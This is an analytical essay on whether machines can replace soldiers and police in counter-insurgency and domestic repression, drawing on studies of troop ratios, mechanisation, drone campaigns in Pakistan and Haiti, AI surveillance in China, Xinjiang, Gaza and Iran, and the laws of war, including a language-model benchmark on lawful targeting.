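The best-known rule for the size of a counter-insurgency force comes from an Army and Marine Corps field manual, quoted in a U.S. Army article. According to the manual, most recommendations fall between 20 and 25 counter-insurgents per 1,000 residents, counting local soldiers and police as well as foreign troops. A city of two million would therefore need 40,000 to 50,000.

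Far fewer would be on the street at once. Suppose a third of the 40,000 work in headquarters, supply and repair, and the rest work 12-hour shifts six days a week. About 11,400 would then be on duty at any moment, or fewer than six per 1,000 residents. If machines took over all the support work, the city would still need almost 27,000 people for patrols, checkpoints and police stations.

The rule was always less firm than it sounds. The manual said that no fixed ratio of troops to enemy fighters ensures success. The 2009 joint doctrine still treated the density of security forces as a useful gauge but left out the figure of 20 per 1,000, as the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) points out.

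Jeffrey Friedman (2011), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, tested proposed troop-density thresholds against 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant in the area of fighting tended to do better, but Friedman found no level at which success became reliable, and no support for the threshold of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants.

Results also depend on which inhabitants a researcher counts. If a country of ten million has 40,000 troops and police and sends them all to one rebellious city of two million, the density is four per 1,000 inhabitants for the country and 20 for the city.

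Meeting the ratio does not guarantee success, as Britain found in Cyprus. By December 1956 it had almost 31,000 soldiers there, alongside 4,764 police. That was about 70 per 1,000 inhabitants, more than three times the ratio, and Britain still failed to win over the Greek Cypriots. Nor has anyone shown that a city of two million needs 40,000 soldiers and police, and a government with machines might manage with fewer. But Friedman found that more troops tend to help, which is a reason to doubt that it could manage with almost none.

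### Did mechanisation make armies worse at this?

States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so much less often in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson argue in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) that the main cause was the mechanisation of armies after the First World War.

A study of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 found that governments with less mechanised armies were more likely to win. It measured mechanisation as the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers, self-propelled artillery and scout cars, across the entire army in the year before the campaign.

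They argue that armies that rely on vehicles get too little information from residents. Vehicles depend on specialised industries outside the war zone and on large bases, often far from where people live. The army has fewer infantry to spare, and its soldiers seldom meet residents. Residents also notice that the soldiers prefer to stay in their armoured vehicles, and doubt that such an army will protect them from the insurgents, so they tell it very little. Without that information, the army ends up using force indiscriminately.

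Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that served in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne Division had few armoured vehicles, and its soldiers lived in and around Mosul and patrolled largely on foot. The heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division patrolled the area around Tikrit mostly in vehicles, and relied more on mass arrests and heavy firepower. The 101st built better relations with residents and learned more from them.

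This is suggestive, but the two areas were very different. Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, and the divisions' commanders had different ideas about the war. The success in Mosul also did not last. A much smaller force replaced the 101st in early 2004, and that November insurgents overran police stations across the city.

The theory had some influence on the war in Afghanistan. According to Scarinzi, General Stanley McChrystal's command there mentioned Lyall and Wilson's research as a source of guidance.

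### Politics, mules and tanks

In *It's All the Rage*, Smith and Toronto (2010) replied that politics had changed at the same time as armies. Once states accepted the principle of self-determination, insurgents gained legitimacy abroad, local elites became less willing to work for foreign rulers, and governments found it harder to use brutal methods. These changes could explain many of the defeats even if vehicles played no part.

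The two explanations are hard to separate because tanks first went into battle in 1916, so there is no evidence from nineteenth-century wars of how a mechanised army would have done under the politics of the time. Lyall and Wilson acknowledged the political obstacles but maintained that armies relying on manpower were still more likely to win.

Scarinzi also found a problem with their measure, which puts Britain at the second-highest level of mechanisation during the Cyprus revolt because it counts soldiers and vehicles that were nowhere near Cyprus. The garrison had no tanks and at most 60 light scout cars, about one for every 500 soldiers. In the mountains, cavalrymen often used mules or horses instead, which were less likely to alert EOKA's lookouts.

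If Lyall and Wilson were right, a force like this should have earned people's trust and learned from them where EOKA was. Scarinzi found that it did neither, and that Britain's intelligence breakthroughs came in other ways. He concludes that political conditions decide these wars.

That is probably too much to conclude from Cyprus. Greek Cypriots were 80% of the population, and their church supported the movement for union with Greece. Britain was fighting to prevent that union, so more patrols were unlikely to change their minds. The case is good evidence that soldiers are not enough, but weaker evidence that they make no difference where people are undecided.

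Some heavily armoured units have also done well. An American brigade built around tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles arrived in Ramadi, in western Iraq, in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and made close to 100 attacks a day. According to Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, the brigade used its armour to clear districts and beat off counter-attacks, then sent out more foot patrols and set up 12 outposts among the residents. Violence fell steadily over nine months, and local information helped the brigade find the remaining cells.

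Van Wie concludes that how commanders use a force matters more than how many vehicles it has. People still have a large role, however. Armour helped most when insurgents were strong enough to hold streets, but once they had gone into hiding, the brigade needed soldiers who could talk to residents.

Van Wie's research with Jacob Walden is also some evidence against the idea that machines make armies careless. In Iraq between 2004 and 2008, ground forces caused 62% of the incidents in which the coalition harmed civilians, and mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than soldiers on foot. Van Wie suggests that a crew behind armour has more time to decide whether to fire, a commander who can check the target, and a more accurate gun. However, he also cites Marius Mehrl's analysis of many conflicts between 1989 and 2016, which found no significant link between mechanisation and civilian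 deaths caused by governments. The result in Iraq may depend on well-trained crews whose enemies had few weapons that could penetrate the armour.

### Can machines listen as well as people?

Unlike a tank, newer machines might be able to take a tip from a shopkeeper. A drone can film a street for days, software can transcribe and translate phone calls, and a chatbot could take anonymous reports in the local dialect at any hour. A small force could now know much more about a town than a mechanised division did in 2003, so Lyall and Wilson's finding does not apply directly to these newer machines.

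Some information still has to be volunteered. Before reporting a neighbour, a resident has to believe that the government will act on the report and that nobody will kill them for making it. A chatbot could help keep reports secret, since insurgents would have no desk sergeant to threaten. But EOKA had spies inside the police, and such a spy could do even more damage with access to a database of tips. Insurgents can also search phones at checkpoints for evidence of reports. An informer who is threatened at night needs someone nearby who can respond.

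Some informants also lie, denouncing creditors, rivals and former husbands. An officer who has worked in a district for a year has some idea of who is feuding with whom. Drone footage can show that a man carries a rifle, but not whether he carries it to guard his goats.

Soldiers also make bargains. In Ramadi, the brigade worked with tribal leaders who turned against al-Qaeda and sent their men to join the police. Software could have translated their conversations, but the leaders were risking their lives on a promise of protection. They needed someone with the authority to make it who would still be there if things went wrong. A government might station armed robots outside a leader's house, but if they broke down or withdrew, he would be in more danger than before.

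There is little public evidence on whether people in a war zone would confide in a machine. They might prefer it to a corrupt policeman, but this could vary greatly from place to place. An army that had already sent most of its soldiers home would find out how local people respond only after it had come to depend on the machines.

### What drone strikes did in Pakistan

Remote force can weaken an armed group even where the attacker has hardly any troops. The best-studied case is the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi compared the timing and location of strikes with those of militant attacks from 2007 to 2011 in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016). Strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks. They were also associated with fewer killings of tribal elders by militants, which matters for counter-insurgency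 because governments often deal with a district through its elders.

These results count against the view that strikes create more attackers than they kill, at least in the short run. They cannot rule out slower effects, such as resentment that leads someone to join a group years later. The CIA also chose when to strike, so part of the decline could have had other causes.

Asfandyar Mir's *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018) found that US drone strikes did damage both by killing commanders and by spreading fear. Militants stayed off their phones, avoided gatherings, moved around less and suspected each other of spying. Mir attributes this to the Americans' detailed knowledge of the local population and their ability to act quickly on a lead. A government that lacks either should expect much less from its drones.

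This partly answers Lyall and Wilson, because the United States gathered a great deal of information without patrolling the villages. But it also had help from Pakistani intelligence and local informants, so it did not do this entirely without people.

The strikes did not give Pakistan's government control of the territory. In June 2014, after ten years of strikes, the Pakistani army sent around 30,000 soldiers into North Waziristan, and close to a million people fled their homes. Many militants crossed into Afghanistan. The Pakistani Taliban regrouped there and stepped up its attacks in Pakistan after 2021.

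### Haiti's drones against the gangs

Haiti came closer to using drones in place of troops. By early 2025, gangs controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and the police were too weak to drive them out. In March the government formed a task force that attacked the gangs with small drones carrying explosives. Vectus Global, a security company run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, helped the task force.

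Most of the gangs want money more than a new government, unlike typical insurgents. But they hold territory, live among its residents and punish informers, so they are about as hard for the police to find as insurgents are.

By January 2026 the drones had killed more than 1,200 people, according to Human Rights Watch. At least 17 were children, and at least 43 were adults who reportedly did not belong to a gang. In September 2025, a strike on the Cité Soleil district killed at least eight children near a gang leader's birthday celebration.

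Those figures would put the civilian share at about 5%, but the real share could well be higher, because few investigators can enter gang-held districts and it is hard to establish who belonged to a gang where everybody has to deal with one. The UN's human-rights chief said that most of the strikes were probably unlawful. Under the rules for police, gang membership does not justify killing someone.

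The drones made it more dangerous for gang leaders to move around and probably slowed their advance into the rest of the capital. But at the end of 2025, gangs still controlled most of Port-au-Prince, and during the year they had also taken ground outside it, including in the town of Mirebalais.

A drone can kill the men at a roadblock, but unless police then occupy the street, the gang can send others. The UN Security Council accepted this in September 2025, when it authorised a Gang Suppression Force of 5,500 soldiers and police for Haiti. Greater Port-au-Prince has about three million people, so even at full strength the force would add fewer than two soldiers or police per 1,000 residents. The old rule of 20 per 1,000 would call for 60,000 in all.

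Haiti is a hard test of counter-insurgency without soldiers because its state was already close to collapse. A richer government could fly more drones, watch more streets and follow up more strikes. But soldiers still had to take the ground in Pakistan, even though the United States had all the drones and surveillance it could reasonably want there.

### Why would a democracy choose the worse method?

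Governments keep trying to do without soldiers, despite their usefulness. One explanation is that generals were trained for a different kind of war. In *The Myth of Military Myopia* (2010), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley offers another, arguing that voters in a democracy can rationally prefer machines even if they know that soldiers would be more likely to win.

The argument depends on who bears the burden of a war. Taxes pay for machines, and richer people pay more tax. Soldiers' deaths and years of service are spread more evenly across the population, particularly under conscription. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore shifts the burden away from the typical voter and towards the rich.

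In an invented example, a country has five voters, who earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 350. All pay tax at the same rate, so the middle voter pays 8% of any bill. Winning the war would be worth 30 to each of them.

| | Machines | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 50% | 60% |
| Cost in taxes, whole country | 100 | 30 |
| Cost in danger and service, each voter | 0 | 10 |
| Expected net benefit to the middle voter | 7 | 5.6 |
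| Expected net benefit to the whole country | −25 | 10 |

The middle voter prefers machines, although they are less likely to win and using them leaves the country as a whole worse off. This voter would also support some wars that would not be worth fighting without machines.

Caverley applies the argument to Vietnam. He finds that President Johnson's administration considered what the public would accept when it chose heavy firepower over a more labour-intensive effort to secure villages. He therefore blames civilian leaders and voters as much as the generals.

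Caverley's argument fits Vietnam, where the United States used conscripts, better than a war fought by volunteers, in which most voters would not serve anyway. Democracies also sometimes choose to rely on soldiers, as the United States did when it sent extra brigades to Iraq in 2007. But if Caverley is even partly right, the popularity of drones is weak evidence that they work. A government may keep buying them because it would lose more votes by winning with infantry than by losing slowly with drones.

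### Would robots make occupation cheap?

Conquest has become less attractive over the last century, partly because occupying a hostile country takes so many lives and so much money. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks automation could reverse this. In a set of slides titled *Democracy and Robots*, he reasons that a state can make what it wants, buy it or take it, and will take it more often if taking becomes cheap. Robots would spare the occupier's soldiers and make it easier to suppress the population. He warns of a possible "second colonial era", in which states with advanced technology dominate those that cannot defend themselves.

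Gartzke expects the motive for occupation to be strategic more often than economic. A powerful state could topple a government that defied it and then stay, as the United States tried to do in Iraq, but with more patience because staying would cost less. He also notes that force is of little use for extracting knowledge work, so an occupier would gain little from a country whose wealth lies in its people's skills.

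The argument seems strongest where an occupier needs little from local people. A small staff with robots and drones might guard a port, an oilfield or a strip of desert, since almost anyone who comes through the fence is an intruder. To govern a city of two million, an occupier also needs tax collectors, judges, interpreters and people to run the water supply. Most would have to be local, and insurgents could kill them as EOKA killed policemen. Guarding each of them at home and on the way to work is a far larger job than guarding a fence.

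Replacing soldiers with robots in an occupation may also shift attacks to civilians. Weaker opponents have often won by killing soldiers until the stronger side went home. Gartzke argues that if there are no soldiers to kill, they must either give in or find another way to inflict casualties, and the obvious one is to attack the occupier's civilians. The occupier might then need more police at home. The contractors and technicians who maintain the robots would also be easy targets.

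## Can automated surveillance and policing replace human security forces?

A government facing unrest at home has an advantage over a foreign occupier because it already holds photographs, addresses and phone records for most of the population. Software can search these much faster than police officers can. But people still have to act on the results, and in China, Israel and Iran this has required a large number of them.

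### What software does and what people still do

Software is best at identifying people. The Moscow metro introduced its facial-recognition system, Sfera, as a way to pay fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Many past protesters also said police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before anyone had planned a protest. In Britain, 13 local police forces use vans with live facial recognition to look for suspects.

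Prediction means identifying people whom nobody suspects yet. In Xinjiang, in western China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines data on residents' movements, phones, health and electricity use, and sends local officials the names of people it marks as suspicious. It uses advanced cameras and sensors, but Sania and colleagues found that simple rules, not machine learning, determine detentions.

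Some security work, such as internet censorship, no longer needs many people. Thousands of Communist Party and police workers used to censor the Chinese internet mostly by hand. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes how algorithms began to assist these censors and sometimes replace them. Deleting a post is easy to automate because it doesn't require anyone to visit the author in person.

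Software can also restrict people's movements. During the pandemic, a red health code on a phone could stop a Chinese resident from travelling. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. The officials did not have to send an officer to each depositor, but they still relied on people elsewhere to enforce the codes.

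Remote-controlled guns, like those on Israel's barrier around Gaza, let a soldier fire from a control room. But no machine in wide use can arrest someone who resists, run a prison or hold a public square against a crowd.

### The calibration dilemma

Prediction would save the most labour if it worked, because police could deal with a few organisers before a protest began. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that prediction leaves autocrats with a "calibration dilemma". Any predictive system needs a threshold, like Lavender's cut-off score. If the threshold is low, the system catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who resent being targeted and whose cases take up police time. Raising it reduces these errors but misses more opponents.

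The dilemma is severe because real threats are usually even rarer than insurgents were in Cyprus. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It finds almost all of the ten but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct.

If an officer needs half an hour to check each alert, checking all of the roughly 10,000 alerts from a single scan takes about 5,000 hours. Three officers could do that in a year, so a single scan would be manageable. If the system produced 10,000 new false alerts every day, the government would need 625 officers working eight-hour shifts just to check them.

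Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. Officials enforced it rigidly for almost three years, protests broke out in November 2022, and the government abruptly dropped most restrictions in December. The example fits loosely because the health codes were meant to predict infection, not dissent, and people were protesting against lockdowns at least as much as against wrong codes. It still shows that enforcing a rigid automated rule can hurt a government politically.

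### Would better AI solve it?

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in saying that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. A 1% error rate produces 10,000 false alerts among a million innocent people, but a system that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 would produce about ten.

The government can reduce the number of innocent people it flags by combining independent evidence. Suppose it runs a second test on everyone the first one flagged, and this test is also 99% accurate, with errors unrelated to those of the first. The second test would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people. A third test, equally accurate and independent of the first two, would leave about one.

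The table compares this with moving the threshold. The error rates for the low and high thresholds and the half-hour per check are invented.

| System | Real threats found, out of 10 | False alerts | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, low threshold | 10 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| One test, 99% accurate | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| One test, high threshold | 5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Two independent tests | 10 | 100 | 55 |
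| Three independent tests | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Two tests that share half their errors | 10 | 5,050 | 2,500 |

The first three rows show the dilemma. The next two avoid it in theory, but the bottom row is probably more realistic. A woman whose brother works abroad may receive calls, money and visitors from abroad. Three databases would then mark her as suspicious for the same innocent reason.

A language model could read someone's file in seconds, so the figure of half an hour per alert may soon be out of date. But using AI to check the alerts has a similar weakness, because a model that reads only the records that set off an alert will repeat many of the same mistakes. A second reviewer would have done the same with the outdated record of the school in Minab. An officer who visits the person's home may learn something that isn't in the records.

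Anastasopoulos and Lian have two better arguments. People adapt once they know what the system looks for, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want calm and inflating threats when they want vigilance. More computing power does little about either problem. It would also be hard to verify that the system was 99% accurate, because with only ten real threats in a million people, all of them in hiding, developers would have very few confirmed cases to test it on.

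The dilemma is therefore a practical obstacle, not a mathematical law. It also matters much less when the police already know whom they are looking for, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept. If officers film a protest of 500 people and compare the faces with identity photographs, everyone in the film was there, so the officers are not looking for ten people in a million.

### Did facial recognition reduce protest in China?

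The best evidence that surveillance AI works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers compiled 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and 28,023 purchase contracts that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies.

Local governments buy more AI after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers instead relied on the fact that some weather makes unrest more likely, especially when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables and their combinations. They then tested whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

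A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the effect of such weather on protests by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half or more, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect. This is evidence against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

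Although the weather is close to random, AI is not randomly distributed across prefectures, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The main estimate is also fairly imprecise, and in some versions is significant only at the 10% level. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only looks powerful.

The figures on police recruitment are more relevant to whether AI can replace people. Beraja and colleagues report that police departments hired fewer new officers a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new jobs were desk jobs. In the working-paper version, *AI-tocracy* (2022), one standard deviation more AI was associated with 0.072 standard deviations fewer hires. That is about six people a year in a prefecture that hired 59 on average, or roughly 10%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level and covers new recruits, not the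 whole force.

Software replaced a few patrol officers. The protest result barely changed when the researchers accounted for past police hiring, so it did not depend on extra recruitment. But facial recognition probably discourages protesters because they expect an officer to come to their home afterwards. Beraja and colleagues do not believe AI is the main reason for China's stability.

### Xinjiang hired police and bought software together

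Xinjiang is a likely place to see surveillance replace police, if it can, because the state watches the region's Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, more closely than almost any other population in the world. In 2009, after deadly riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, the government restored order only by rushing in 14,000 armed police and special units, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*.

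The data systems that came later did not reduce the demand for police. The Jamestown Foundation found that Xinjiang advertised 90,866 security-related jobs between August 2016 and July 2017, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009. Much of the recruitment in these years was for poorly trained assistant police on contracts. Advertisements don't show how many people were hired, but Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* cites an estimate of 478 police and related posts per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. That estimate excludes the centrally commanded armed police.

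A leaked bulletin shows some of what these people did. In one week of June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures, according to Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019). Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials placed 2,096 more under preventive surveillance.

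Spending half an hour on each name on the list would have taken about 12,200 hours, or a full working week for 305 officers. Finding, transporting and guarding more than 16,000 people must have taken many more hours. People also supplied some of the data, since officials could use the system to report a resident for donating to a mosque or preaching without permission.

The authorities in Xinjiang avoided much of the calibration dilemma by not caring about false alerts. A government willing to intern anyone who looks suspicious does not need to find the ten real threats. It still needs enough police to contain the anger that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect, and the authorities hired them. The software made those police more effective, and may have made poorly trained recruits more useful, because an officer with a list of names does not need to know the neighbourhood.

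The recruitment may have been a one-time effort, and a smaller force might be able to keep control now that the cameras, files and fear are in place. The figures from 2017 can't show whether this is true.

### The barrier around Gaza

Guarding a fence should be an easier job for machines than policing a region like Xinjiang. By the end of 2021 Israel had finished a barrier around Gaza with cameras, sensors, remote-controlled machine guns and an underground wall to block tunnels. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that an investigation by the Israeli military concluded that the military had stationed fewer troops on the border because it trusted the barrier.

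On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to bomb communication towers, surveillance centres and remote-controlled guns, while snipers shot out cameras. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* (2023) reports that the attackers then broke through the fence in about 30 places. Israeli planners had assumed a worst case of about 70 infiltrators coming from two locations, but about 5,000 came in several waves. Only 767 soldiers were stationed along the boundary, according to security sources cited in Middle East Eye's *Israeli army concludes Hamas defeated it on 7 October*, and the division responsible for it was out of action for around ten hours.

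Ynet's *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists* describes a lookout who used a remote-controlled heavy machine gun that day to kill attackers fleeing in a stolen Humvee. One person with a working remote-controlled gun can cover a long stretch of fence. But if many guns and cameras depend on the same few towers, an enemy can disable them all by destroying those towers.

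Technology was not the only reason so few soldiers were there. The army had moved forces to the West Bank. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that about half the usual weekday number were at the Nahal Oz base because of a leave policy based on the assumption that Hamas would attack only on weekdays. Lookouts had also reported unusual movements before the attack, and their reports reached senior commanders, but nobody understood what they meant, according to an inquiry described by Israel National News.

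Officers and the defence ministry also disagree about what the barrier was for. An officer quoted by The Jerusalem Post said the fence was meant only to delay attackers by 15 minutes. Another called the "smart barrier" a fiction and said its two robots patrolled when journalists visited. The ministry replied that it had built the fence to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives, and that the sensors did provide early warning. Only 122 million of the project's estimated 5 billion shekels was spent on the above-ground part, so a better fence might have held for longer.

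Even by the ministry's account, the barrier could warn soldiers and slow an attacker, but it could not defeat a large assault. A 15-minute delay is useful if enough troops can arrive in that time. Israel kept fewer soldiers nearby because it had the machines, although the machines' main value was in showing soldiers where to go. This was a military assault by a well-prepared enemy, so it is weaker evidence about policing a crowd, but an insurgent movement could attack cameras and towers in the same way.

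### Iran's uprising of January 2026

Iran had also invested in surveillance. After the 2022 protests, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many continued to disobey. The next uprising began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025 over the state of the economy. It spread to all 31 provinces and around 190 cities, according to Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026).

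On 8 January the authorities shut down the internet across Iran, and the killing increased sharply. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) documents that security forces fired rifles and shotguns at protesters from the streets and from the roofs of houses, mosques and police stations. These forces included the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij militia, the police and plain-clothes agents. In provincial cities they had explicit orders to shoot indiscriminately, according to *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) by the Center for Human Rights in Iran. Much of the killing happened within about 48 hours, according to Iran International, an exile news outlet.

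Estimates of the dead vary widely. Iran Human Rights published a verified count of 3,428 protesters killed. The UK Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) cites a human-rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091. The agency also recorded 42,324 arrests. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence rather than technological control. That seems right for the two days that decided the outcome, but it is less clear for the weeks that followed, when cameras and phone records may have helped the police find many of the people they arrested. There is little public evidence on how many were found this way. Iran's camera system was also weaker than China's, so its failure does not prove that a better one would have failed.

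The size of the crowds may explain why facial recognition seems to have discouraged protest in China while cameras did not stop this uprising. Suppose cameras identify everyone who joins a protest, but the city has only enough police to arrest 1,000 people in the days afterward. Each protester's chance of arrest is 50% if 2,000 people march, but only 0.2% if 500,000 do.

Better identification could not have raised that limit, and the government instead made it immediately dangerous to be on the street. For that it needed many armed men willing to shoot at their fellow citizens. Witnesses in the Kurdish city of Sanandaj said the government had also brought in militia fighters from Iraq.

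## Could machines apply the laws of war better than soldiers, and who answers for their errors?

Keeping humans in control does not guarantee lawful conduct. The security forces who fired on Iran's crowds in January 2026 knew what killing was, as did most people who have committed war crimes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He believes that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If so, he thinks, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

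### Fear and the decision to fire

Arkin traces war crimes to causes such as revenge after heavy losses, poor training, frustration and unclear orders. Soldiers' attitudes may also contribute. In a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Ethical Killing Machines*.

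His best argument concerns self-preservation. Suppose a man walks towards a checkpoint with one hand under his coat, and the guard sees a 20% chance that he is an attacker. If the guard waits and the man is an attacker, the guard dies. If the guard fires and the man is harmless, a civilian dies. To minimise the expected loss, the guard should fire only if the chance of an attack is greater than:

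value of the civilian's life ÷ (value of the civilian's life + value of what the guard would lose)

A guard who values both lives equally has a threshold of 50% and holds fire. A frightened guard who values his own life nine times as much has a threshold of 10%, so he shoots. If the army posts a robot there instead and counts its loss as one ninety-ninth of a life, the threshold rises to 99%. (All these figures are invented.)

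But a robot that a soldier steers from a bunker has the same advantage, because the soldier is not in danger either. Fear is therefore a good reason to move soldiers out of danger, but they can still decide when to fire. The army also chooses the robot's threshold for firing. If the robot guards 200 sleeping soldiers, a missed attack could kill many of them, so the army may set it to fire early.

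Another of Arkin's arguments does apply to remote operators. Under stress, people tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this probably happened in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Software need not have this weakness, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person could read it all.

### How good is the soldier in the comparison?

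In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. He cites decades of psychological research to dispute this picture.

In one series of experiments he describes, police officers glimpsed men holding guns or harmless objects and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. American military cadets made more such errors after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another study, students holding a gun were more likely to think that other people had guns too. Patriot operators judged the same aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received information about it.

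Heller also reworks an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects a soldier to understand the scene and a machine to identify two armed people. Heller accepts that a human would probably understand the scene better than a machine if the toys looked real and the mother's words were unclear. He then supposes that the soldier has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and that the children are fifteen-year-old boys. Many soldiers would shoot under those conditions.

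This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks human judgement is reliable in combat. But Heller compares today's soldiers with the machines he expects in the future. Software can also acquire prejudices from the data its developers use. Lavender's scores rested partly on data about civil defence workers, and a program that has learned to associate such people with militants will do so even though it has no emotions.

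Kyle Bogosian, a writer who served in an artillery unit, thinks the contrast between thoughtful soldiers and mechanical killing is false. Soldiers memorise rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm for when they may use deadly force. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for risks to civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires, but nobody stops to consider whether the strike as a whole is moral. He adds that if armies judge machines competent enough to replace people in battlefield decisions, the machines will probably be at least as good as people at avoiding errors.

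This argument has some merit. An army has strong reasons not to buy a weapon that attacks its own troops, and a weapon that can recognise their uniforms can probably recognise other uniforms. If a government also sets the rules for all its machines centrally, none of them will massacre a village out of rage.

However, the argument that militarily useful systems will also be safe for civilians is weakest in counter-insurgency, where fighters and civilians dress alike. Friendly troops can carry beacons that identify them, which civilians lack. Armies have also used flawed systems, such as Lavender and the prototype drones that the US military rushed to war. Centrally set rules prevent atrocities only when the government wants to prevent them.

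Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite him. He expects his robots to outperform soldiers first in wars between states, in narrow situations and alongside human troops, and does not offer them as a short-term answer for counter-insurgency. He supports a moratorium until they meet international standards.

### What the newest models can do

Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, wrote in 2023 that giving a machine common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he thought was decades away. He was too pessimistic, because language models can now discuss the law and the facts of an unfamiliar situation in some detail.

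*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The dilemmas included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings, and experts in military law annotated each scenario. The paper measured how often a model recommended something lawful when a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, 31%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations.

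A score of 92% is hard to judge without knowing how tired officers would do on the same scenarios. The benchmark also dates from March 2026, so the best models have probably improved. Even so, an 8% error rate could matter at the pace of the Iran campaign, which averaged about 340 targets a day. If one target in ten posed a dilemma of this kind, that rate would produce nearly three unlawful recommendations a day.

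The difference between large and small models matters more for autonomous weapons, because a drone whose radio link is jammed cannot consult a large model in a data centre and depends on whatever software its onboard hardware can run. Li and colleagues found that models performed much worse when they were compressed to run on such hardware, and also when information was removed from the scenarios. Models did much better when they reasoned explicitly before answering, but that takes time and computing power.

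Better AI will probably solve much of this, since small models improve too. It is less clear that better AI will solve the problem of missing information, which affects machines as well as people. The test also describes each scenario in words, so a model is told that a child is holding a toy gun and does not have to recognize this itself.

### Raised hands and white flags

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a machine will struggle to recognise surrender, because it must recognise an intention and the signs vary between armies. Heller replies that the law concerns what people do. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Soldiers normally do so by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, or by coming out of shelter with a white flag. An aircrew can waggle the plane's wings,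 and a ship can lower its flag. Spotting these signals is mostly object recognition, and Heller cites a 2023 paper for the claim that existing weapons can recognise raised hands.

Some enemies fake surrender in order to attack, which is a war crime. Heller points out that this trick works on humans, or it would have died out long ago. A machine could also wait until someone who appeared to be surrendering reached for a rifle, because it would not be afraid.

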